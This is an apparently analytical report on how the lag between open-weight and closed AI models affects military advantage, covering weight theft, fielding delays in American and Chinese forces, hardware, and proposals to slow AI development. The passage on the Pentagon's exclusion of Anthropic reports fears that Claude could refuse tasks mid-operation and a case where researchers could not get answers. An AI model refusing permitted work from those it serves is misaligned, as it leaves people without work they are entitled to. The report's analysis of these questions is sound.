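A state that stole a closed model's weights would have the model itself, without the loss in capability that comes from training a copy. Its lag would be zero, or negative if it stole the weights before the model's release. This would not appear in any benchmark series, because the state would have good reason to keep the model secret.

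A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model, and would soon fall behind again unless it could also steal the next one. But it could train its own models on the stolen model's outputs, including all of its reasoning, and there would be no account for anyone to ban. The theft might eventually show up as an unexplained improvement in the thief's own models.

Weights are large files, which helps defenders somewhat. The 600 gigabytes of Kimi K2 Thinking would take 80 minutes to send at one gigabit per second, but eight weeks at one megabit per second. A laboratory can therefore slow a remote thief by limiting the traffic that leaves the machines where it stores weights. This wouldn't stop an employee from carrying a copy out on a drive.

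RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the best-known public assessment of weight theft, identifies 38 kinds of attack and defines five levels of security. The lowest level should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand the most capable states when they make a theft a top priority. RAND found that the highest level would require measures that still needed development, including special hardware and completely isolated networks.

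Laboratories have tightened security since then. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said it had encrypted saved copies of the model and restricted access, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. An outsider can't judge from this whether a determined intelligence service could still get the weights.

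## How a lag between models becomes a lag between armed forces

Before an armed force can use a newly released model, its staff have to install it on a secure network, test it, connect it to the relevant reports and sensor data, and learn to use it. The fielding delay is the time from a model's release to its routine use. If two forces have different fielding delays, the lag between them can be much shorter or much longer than the lag between their countries' models.

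### Adding up the delays

A simple sum illustrates this. Suppose an American company releases a closed model that only American forces can use, and a rival waits for an open-weight model of equal ability:

edge in service = model lag + rival's fielding delay − own fielding delay

The same six-month lag between models can give American forces no lead or a long one, depending on how quickly each side fields them. Suppose a closed model is released on 1 January and an open model matches it on 1 July. If American forces need 12 months to field the closed model and the rival needs six to field the open one, both have the capability in service on the following 1 January, and the Americans have no lead. If the Americans need only two months and the rival needs 12, the Americans have it on 1 March and the rival on 1 July of the next year, a lead of 16 months.

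The edge can also be negative. If the lag is the same six months, but the Americans take 18 months to field the capability and the rival takes six, the rival has it in service six months before the Americans do.

The sum counts from public release, but a force that works with a laboratory might get a model earlier, making its own delay negative. It also leaves out the possibility that a rival builds or steals an equivalent before any open one appears. Fielding rarely happens on a single date, since some units get a model long before others. The sum also estimates only how long an advantage lasts, not how much it matters. A sixteen-month lead in processing travel forms would not win a war, and a force that has a model may still use it badly, as Horowitz's and Ding's work suggests.

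Armed forces also have to keep replacing their models. If a force fields each new model three months after release but updates only once a year, its model is between three and 15 months old, and nine months old on average. A rival that took six months to field each model but updated every two months would use models seven months old on average. The rival force would trail by two months less than its country's models do, even though it takes longer to field each one.

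### How soon American forces get new models

Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model, roughly matched GPT-4 after about 14 months. Anyone with the hardware could therefore run a comparable model about four months before American analysts could use GPT-4 on that cloud.

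The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, wants to make this delay much shorter. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy their latest models "within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

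ChatGPT took much longer than 30 days to reach GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said other companies' models would soon follow. In June OpenAI expected to join in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT became available on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). xAI's Grok arrived on the same day, and both are approved on GenAI.mil only for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A new vendor's first approval probably takes longer than an update from a vendor already on the platform, and the 30-day target mostly concerns updates. No public figures show how often the department meets the target.

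Companies seem to be getting onto the classified networks faster. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their technology on its most sensitive networks, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*. Newer vendors told Reuters that getting onto secret and top-secret networks now took less than three months, down from 18 or more, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. These vendors want the military's business, which gives them a reason to describe the process favorably. Agreements can also come well before working systems. One of the eight companies, Reflection AI, had not yet released a model when it signed, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft,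 and Nvidia*.

The table puts these delays into the sum, with a model lag of six months and an assumed rival delay of six.

| American delay | Length in months | Edge in months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to the top-secret cloud | 18 | −6 |
| ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, from the platform's launch | Almost 9 | About 3 |
| New vendors to classified networks in 2026, by their own account | Under 3 | Over 9 |
| Official target for new models | 1 | 11 |

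The American delay alone changes the edge by 17 months, while published estimates of the model lag range only from about two to ten months. If the vendors are right that the delay on classified networks has fallen from 18 months to three, that 15-month gain is more than export controls could plausibly have added to the lag over the same period.

These delays end once people can open the model, even if they can't yet use it well. More than 1.7 million of the department's roughly three million personnel had tried GenAI.mil by the end of August, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. But in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents or connect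 the model to an inbox or other software. This is one person's impression, and access to these tools may vary, since a Defense Department team was teaching some sailors to build agents in July. Still, a force that can use a frontier model only through a chat window lacks some of the capabilities that the benchmarks measure.

Some units have gone further and use commercial models for planning, logistics and targeting, according to Reuters. The American military used Claude during the conflict with Iran and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to TechSpot. American forces now probably take months to field software that fits into an existing system, which is longer than the weeks Anthropic expects and much shorter than the years forecast in The Cipher Brief. New weapons or new ways of organising units would take longer.

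### Losing access to a closed model

A force can also lose access to a model after fielding it. Claude was one of the few models on the Pentagon's classified networks, where it was used mostly through Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting software. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". On 3 March 2026 Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

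Replacing Claude took months. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the work in Maven had moved "months ago", Vincent reported. The department's deadline to stop using all Anthropic products was 30 September, almost seven months after the ban. Michael admitted that relying on a single model from any company had been a mistake, because another vendor's model could just as easily have fallen behind the frontier.

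How much the ban hurt the Pentagon depends on how good the replacements are. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", while staff and contractors had told Reuters in the spring that Claude was superior and that they didn't want to give it up. OpenAI's models had improved in between, so both may have been right. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 87 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical computer tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. If the Pentagon had Astra by then, losing Anthropic's models hardly set it back on that measure. But a force's lead should be measured from the best model it is allowed to use, so whenever Anthropic is two months ahead of its American competitors, the ban shortens the American lead by two months.

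The lawsuits over the ban show that the Pentagon also feared that a model it still had could refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation, and that people could die as a result. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September. The government's evidence included a case in which researchers at one agency could not get Claude to answer their questions, and a possible operation that Anthropic had described as a breach of its terms of use. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the judges accepted that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no way to reach a copy after deployment. A closed model can therefore still refuse a task when it runs on an isolated network, where the vendor can't interfere with it.

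The exclusion may not last. In August a California court ruled that the Pentagon's use of a different law against Anthropic was illegal. In November the government asked the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the other case, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court's record suggests that it will probably rehear the case, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026).

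Armed forces can also lack access to a model for reasons unrelated to military contracts. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026, any allied force that depended on it would have lost it. Anthropic also limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking ability. According to Republic World, it was unclear in May whether the Pentagon was one of them, so the American military may have lacked the best model for finding software flaws while private companies were using it.

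The Pentagon can guard against losing access to a model by using open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Its agreement with Nvidia covers the company's open Nemotron models, which the military can inspect and modify. But a force that used only open-weight models would give up the whole advantage that comes from the model lag. Its edge over a rival with the same models would be the rival's fielding delay minus its own, so it would have an edge only if it fielded them faster.

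### DeepSeek and Qwen in the Chinese military

The public evidence on the People's Liberation Army (PLA) comes mostly from tenders, patents and research papers. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) use procurement documents to argue that the PLA is adopting DeepSeek. They report that PLA experts want to connect it to the whole chain of command, communications, intelligence and reconnaissance. They also found that some powerful institutions inside the PLA are in favour and others are sceptical.

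Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek models and only one that referred to DeepSeek's main domestic rival, Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes further requests, published over three years, to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other developers. Some of these companies also have closed models, so a tender that names the company does not always mean that the PLA wants open weights.

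The PLA has probably used foreign models too. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged it "very likely" that the PLA and China's defence industry had adapted foreign and domestic language models for intelligence work, but only "likely" that the PLA had bought such tools. American open-weight models can therefore also shorten the lag for Chinese forces.

Papers, patents, tenders and contracts don't establish that a system is in routine use. Hundreds of such documents describe projects like robot dogs and drone swarms that recognise targets on their own, according to The Decoder's *China's military uses domestic AI models like Deepseek and Alibaba's Qwen*. A paper or patent shows that someone had an idea and perhaps built a prototype, but the system may never be deployed. A tender shows that a unit wants something and has money for it, and a contract shows that a supplier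 has agreed to provide it.

Contracts are better evidence than tenders. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* counts 764 AI-related contracts won by private companies without declared state ownership, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions won. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. The PLA evidently has suppliers outside the slow state arms industry, although a contract for an AI product need not involve a language model.

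*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the largest study of what the PLA wants, examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from January 2023 to the end of December 2024. DeepSeek published R1 three weeks after that period ended, so the data come slightly too early to help with open-weight models. CSET concludes from the requests that China has embraced prototyping and rapid acquisition timelines, which would shorten its fielding delay. It also sensibly recommends watching for "early signs of operational deployment", which requests can't show.

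The Chinese fielding delay is therefore mostly unknown. The tenders that Reuters saw suggest PLA units were asking for DeepSeek-based systems within nine months of R1's release. If a unit issued a tender six months after the release and received a working system six months later, its delay would be 12 months (both numbers are invented). The delay could be much shorter for units that downloaded the model themselves, since they wouldn't have needed a tender, and much longer where a supplier delivered late or the system didn't work. Neither those downloads nor secret purchases would appear in public records.

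The first model is probably the slowest to field. Once a unit has the chips, a secure network and software built around DeepSeek, it can replace R1 with a later DeepSeek model fairly easily. Cheung and Lau report that PLA experts see DeepSeek as an evolving architecture rather than a single product. The Pentagon has had a similar experience with its vendors. A Chinese delay of 12 months for the first system might therefore fall to two or three for the next, which would shorten the American lead by nine or ten months even if the model lag stayed the same.

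Qian's warning against mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements applies to these tenders. It applies just as well to the Pentagon's 30-day target.

### What a download gives other states

A state can download an open-weight model for free, and its forces can run it on an isolated network and train it further on their own language and documents. No foreign company can cut the state off or forbid a particular use. The download doesn't provide chips, electricity, engineers or intelligence for the model to analyse, and the state gets the next model only if a developer publishes that too.

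Running the best open models takes serious hardware. The weights of Kimi K3 come to about 1.56 terabytes in 96 files, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of that follows from the number of parameters:

memory for the weights = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. Each chip must hold its share of the weights in memory, with room left for the text it is processing. The makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommend at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several machines for many users. With Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, which has 144 gigabytes of memory, a state would need 11 chips just to store the weights.

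Most governments can obtain the necessary hardware, though most battalions cannot. A government that rents hardware instead depends on a foreign provider again and has to send its secrets to that provider's machines.

Open models that run on smaller hardware are further behind the frontier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. Epoch had published no newer edition by the end of October 2026, but Mozilla's data can be used for a rough update. On 1 September 2026, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, the best that fits on one chip scored 40, and the top score was about 63. GPT-5.4 scored 51 on nearly the same version of the index when it came out in early March, so the frontier gained about 12 points in six months, or two points a month.

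| Where the model runs | Points below the top score | Approximate lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Large cluster | 3 | 1.5 |
| One server | 10 | 5 |
| One chip | 23 | 11.5 |

The one-server figure is plausible, since 52.6 points is just above the score of GPT-5.4, a model then six months old. The one-chip figure is less certain because it assumes that the frontier also rose by two points per month before March. It may also be too low for consumer hardware. Inkling-Small, an open model that fits on one chip according to Tom's Hardware, needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, several times what any consumer graphics chip has. On a consumer chip, the lag in late 2026 was probably about a year, perhaps somewhat more.

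This index also gives large open models a shorter lag than most other measures do, so the differences between the rows are more useful than the lag in each row. Compared with a large cluster, running on one server adds three and a half months to the lag, and running on one chip adds ten. If the lag on a cluster is six months, it is nine and a half months on one server and 16 on one chip.

### Drones and units without a network

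Armed forces can't always use a cluster, even if they own one. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that relies on a model in a distant data centre isn't much use without a connection. Sending video back for analysis takes time and gives the enemy a signal to locate. A submarine has to stay silent for long periods, and a headquarters near the front may lose its connection for days. A ship or a headquarters can carry a server, but a small drone can't, because a desktop graphics card alone may draw more power than the drone needs to fly.

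A drone's computer might have eight gigabytes of memory. A model with seven billion parameters at four bits each takes 3.5 gigabytes, so it would fit. DeepSeek's distilled model of that size came close to R1 in mathematics but not in science. A small model can be very good at a narrow skill if its developers train it for that, and a drone's job is often narrow, such as following a road or recognising a vehicle.

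For such jobs, engineers mostly use small, specialised vision programs rather than language models, so the lag between Kimi and Claude is very weak evidence of who has the better vision programs. The closest published estimate comes from Epoch AI's test of visual and spatial reasoning, which uses 60 photographs from three assemblies of IKEA furniture. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on that test in September 2026. But recognising a half-built bookcase in good light is very different from recognising a camouflaged tank, and the models tested did not have to run on a drone's computer.

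The fielding delay is also different for drones. A data centre operator can replace a model once for all users, but a force with 10,000 drones has to test the new model on each type of aircraft and install it on every one, including any in storage or at the front. A country that builds and loses drones quickly might have less trouble, because it can put the newest model in each new batch.

### Rivals that build models and states that download them

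The sum at the beginning suits a state that waits for a download. China doesn't have to wait. Its forces can work with DeepSeek or Alibaba before a release, use models whose weights never become public, and ask a developer for a special version. The PLA gets a capability by whichever route is faster:

edge over a builder = the smaller of (*L* + *R*) and (*B* + *S*) − own fielding delay

*L* is the lag to a matching open-weight model, and *R* is the rival's delay in fielding it. *B* is the time until the rival's own laboratories have a matching model, whether or not they release it, and *S* is the delay in fielding that one. Suppose *L* and *R* are both six months, *B* is four months, *S* is three and the American delay in fielding is two. The rival could field a downloaded model after 12 months or its own after seven. Subtracting the American delay leaves an edge of five months, rather than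 the ten it would be if the rival could only download a model. Theft would add a third route, possibly much shorter.

A state that only downloads models has to wait for the weights and then find hardware to run them. Suppose the lag is again six months, having only one server adds another 3.5 months, and the state takes 12 months to field the model while the United States again takes two. The American edge over that state is then 19.5 months. These numbers are also invented, except for the server penalty, but it is realistic that the same lag gives the United States a much longer edge over a small state with a few servers than over China.

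The two edges also respond to different policies. American chip controls and better defences against distillation could slow Chinese laboratories, which would lengthen both *B* and the edge over China. If China stopped publishing weights, *B* would not change, but every state that depends on downloads would wait longer, unless an American or European developer published an equally good model. China would also gain an edge over those states.

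## Whether a lead of a few months can be decisive

A state that fields new models quickly can turn a six-month lead into several months of exclusive use. Whether that matters in a war depends on how much more its models can do than its rival's, and on whether it keeps any of the benefit after the rival catches up.

### A constant lag and a growing difference

Measured in task length, the difference in ability between open and closed models grows even if the lag never changes. According to scaling01, the best models' time horizon for software tasks doubles about every four months. If open models follow the same curve *L* months later, then:

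closed horizon / open horizon = 2^(*L* / 4)

A lag of four months is always a factor of two, and a lag of eight months a factor of four. But the difference in hours keeps growing, as it does here from an assumed starting point of eight hours:

| | Closed models | Open models, four months behind | Open models, eight months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| One year later | 64 hours | 32 hours | 16 hours |
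| Two years later | 512 hours | 256 hours | 128 hours |

In the last row, closed models can do about three months of full-time work, and open models four months behind can do half as much.

The table assumes that both groups improve at the same rate and that the doubling continues. Mozilla put the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months, which would make a four-month lag a factor of 1.7 instead of two. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the later rows are extrapolation. A horizon also requires success only half the time, which is a low standard for military use.

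On the ECI, the gap over the same period is constant, because scores rise 1.5 points a month and a model four months behind is always six points behind. This is consistent with the horizon scale, because on these assumptions every six points on the ECI corresponds to another doubling of the horizon. How much the extra ability is worth to an armed force depends on the job.

### Tasks with a ceiling

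Many military jobs need a certain level of ability and benefit little from more. In planning routes for supply trucks, for example, there is a best plan for a given set of roads and loads, and once an open model can find it, a more capable model can't do better. The leader's advantage in that job ends as soon as the rival fields the open model, however far ahead the newest closed models are.

The formula behind the ECI shows how such an advantage fades. Suppose a task has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1 (both numbers are invented), and the open model is eight points behind, the average gap that Epoch AI found in early 2026. A closed model with 150 points succeeds 73 per cent of the time, and an open one with 142 points 55 per cent. After both have gained 30 points, which takes 20 months at the usual pace, the closed model succeeds 98 per cent of the time and the open one 96 per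 cent. The open model still fails about twice as often, which could matter if each failure meant losing a ship, but for most jobs the two would be interchangeable.

Breaking into a network that the other side defends with its own AI has no such ceiling, because the task gets harder as the defender's model improves. In the formula, the defender's capability takes the place of the fixed difficulty:

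chance that the attack succeeds = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(attacker's capability − defender's capability)))

With the same steepness, an attacker who is eight points ahead succeeds 69 per cent of the time, and the rate is the same 20 months later if both sides have gained 30 points. Real attackers and defenders don't start out equal, so the exact figure means little. But a constant lag gives a constant edge in a contest, whereas the edge on a fixed task shrinks as both sides improve. Jamming, deception and planning against an opponent who is also planning are contests too. Some fixed tasks can also become contests. Recognising tanks in photographs has a ceiling at first, but no longer does once the enemy uses a model to design better camouflage.

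When both sides' models are good enough for a job, the side that can run more copies can do more of it, and a rival that downloads a good model's weights doesn't get the chips to run it. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He argues that it could therefore run about nine times as many AI workers, including military ones, even if the two countries' models were equally good. If China put half its compute into research and the United States used the same amount for research, the United States would have 17 times as much left for running models (8.5 units against 0.5, where China's total is 1). Most of this compute belongs to companies with customers, so a government would have to buy or requisition it.

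### Gains that outlast the lead

A short lead can also have lasting effects. A state with better hacking tools might use them to copy a rival's codes, war plans or weapon designs. When the rival catches up, it can change its codes and plans if it knows about the theft, but it can't take back the designs. Secret knowledge of flaws in the rival's software is less durable, because an equally good model can help the rival find and fix them. Repairs to a state's own software last, since a rival that later gets an equally good model will find fewer flaws to exploit.

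Chinese officials take this possibility seriously, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a July Reuters report in The Straits Times. Two sources told Reuters that authorities were deeply worried about Claude Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws and feared Washington might use the model against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, said China needed a Mythos of its own.

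Chinese companies also have exclusive access to their own models for periods of time. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3.

For one-off gains, the relevant lag is the forward-looking one, the time a rival will need to match the leader's newest model. In July 2026, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the ECI but projected that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The interval around that 11-month lag ran from almost nine months to more than 14. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score suggests that the projected lag was too long, at least on the Progress Index. In early November, seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, K3.1 Pro matched Claude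 Fable 5.1 on that index. Fable 5.1 is the successor to a model that scored about the same as Mythos Preview on the ECI.

Seven months is enough time for a great deal of spying if the leader already has targets, operators and a way in. If the leader takes four months to field the model, only three months of the lead remain. The public cannot know whether either government has gained such an advantage from a temporary lead, because a successful operation would stay secret.

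### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead of months would matter much more if it grew, which could happen if the laboratories with the most chips use them to run the most AI researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. He thinks this might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The gain is smaller than 3.5 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate or wait for one another's work. If the American laboratories kept up that pace and the Chinese ones progressed at normal speed:

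lead after *t* months = starting lead + (1.9 − 1) × *t*

A six-month lead would grow to almost 17 months within a year.

American laboratories have had more compute for years, yet the measured lag has fluctuated without a clear trend. Copying is the most likely reason. According to ChinaTalk, the think tank IFP puts the leading American laboratories' compute advantage at 16 to one. IFP estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation halves that lead. For the lead to keep growing, AI would have to speed up the leaders' research by more than copying helps the followers. That is more likely if laboratories keep their best models for their own research, because others can't distil a model without access to it.

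Followers can also use AI in their research. Scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write code that uses chips efficiently. Such code makes experiments run faster, and any laboratory with enough hardware can download K3 and use it to write that code.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In April Epoch AI's Anson Ho considered the gains from using AI to develop AI too small to change the competition. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, although it used its own models to make these ratings.

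So far, public measures don't show the leaders increasing their lead. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025, and Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of 1.3 points a month, slightly slower than the pace before GPT-5. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 64 days at release, compared with 95 for Kimi K3. But any acceleration that began in the summer would barely show up in these figures yet.

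Some writers expect a lead in AI to decide wars outright. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He thinks economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year, so that within a decade the leaders' economies would dwarf everyone else's. This scenario needs a lead of years or one that keeps growing, because a constant lag of a few months would leave the economies close in size. If two equally large economies both grew by 30 per cent a year and one started four months later, it would be only about 8 per cent smaller.

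### How large a lead a slowdown needs

Amodei's proposal to slow AI development has three steps. In the first, which Anthropic has already committed to, companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In the second, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

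As long as China doesn't slow down, the American lead limits how much time a slowdown can gain. If American laboratories work at a fraction *a* of full speed and Chinese ones at a higher fraction *c*, then before China draws level:

delay gained = lead × (1 − *a*) / (*c* − *a*)

Suppose American companies have a six-month lead and halve their speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. After 12 months the lead is gone, and American models are six months behind where they would have been. Slowing by a different amount changes how long this takes, but the delay is still six months. So with the leads measured in 2026, American companies could not delay their models by a year or two on their own without falling behind.

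They could gain more if Chinese laboratories slowed down for lack of American work to copy. If *c* fell to three-quarters in the same example, the delay would double to 12 months. ChinaTalk argues that something like this would happen, and concludes that limits on American companies' compute or methods would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. If companies instead kept developing at full speed and held each model back longer before release, followers would have older models to learn from, and the true gap might widen. The published lag could still shrink, because it starts at the closed model's release.

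Parrack thinks the United States can slow down and stay ahead because its main advantage is compute, not its models' lead of a few months. A rival could erase that lead overnight by stealing weights, but it could not quickly acquire nine times as many chips. He suggests that American laboratories could, for example, use twice as much compute for research as China does, still extend their lead, and devote the rest to safety and security. He adds that a steadier pace might lose little time, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. His estimate of research speed compares single laboratories, though, and the American edge would be smaller if China pooled several companies' chips in one project.

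The main weakness in Amodei's argument is that he doesn't say how large a lead would be enough. The people Qian asked in Washington couldn't say either. Without a figure, a government can always postpone slowing down until it is further ahead. Judging by Amodei's own numbers, a delay of one to two years would need a lead of the same length if China won't slow down at all. Anthropic hopes the democracies could have such a lead by 2028, but it is longer than any of the main estimates of the lag in 2026.

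Bauschard asks which capabilities the United States would need to lead in, and how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A lead big enough to reassure the United States would probably alarm China, which might race harder. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. He asks why anyone should assume the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, alliances and everything else that wins wars.

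### If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing weights

If Chinese laboratories kept their weights private, the lag between open and closed models would grow, though China would still have the same models. On 3 December 2026 the lag was about three months on Raschka's measure, and the best American open-weight model trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three more months. If no Chinese weights had been public, the lag would have been about six months. An observer who used this lag to judge China's armed forces would have concluded that they had fallen three months further behind, when only the publishing policy had changed.

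China might lose a little in practice if its laboratories stopped publishing their models. Thorbecke argues in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* that Chinese laboratories improve quickly partly because they can build on one another's published models.

Some of China's best models are already closed. In April 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus only as a hosted service, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes this to the companies' need to make money. By July the top products of both Alibaba and ByteDance were closed, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. The lag between open and closed models therefore does not reflect the best work of two of China's richest technology companies.

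The Chinese government may add limits of its own. On 16 October it proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list, which would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must already register such exports, although the rules are still in draft. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) gives thresholds for AI models that include 10^26 FLOP of computing, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten. DeepSeek-R1 used about one twenty-fifth of that computing, but Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is well over the parameter threshold.

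The draft exempts access through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Foreign testers could therefore still compare many Chinese models with American ones if the weights became private, although the developers would see the test questions.

So far the draft has not stopped the releases. On 22 October an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights two weeks later. The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as Beijing making clear that it could cut off the supply.

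Beijing also has reasons to keep the weights public. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that open models spread Chinese technology abroad, undercut expensive American services, and suit companies that have too few chips to serve every customer themselves. He infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, but thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests could change their minds. Trivium China, in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, likewise says only a major security incident could reverse the policy.

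Companies can also remove some militarily useful abilities from a model before publishing its weights. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking skills of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. If the companies kept more capable versions, and the Chinese state can use them, tests of the published weights will overstate how far China trails in hacking.
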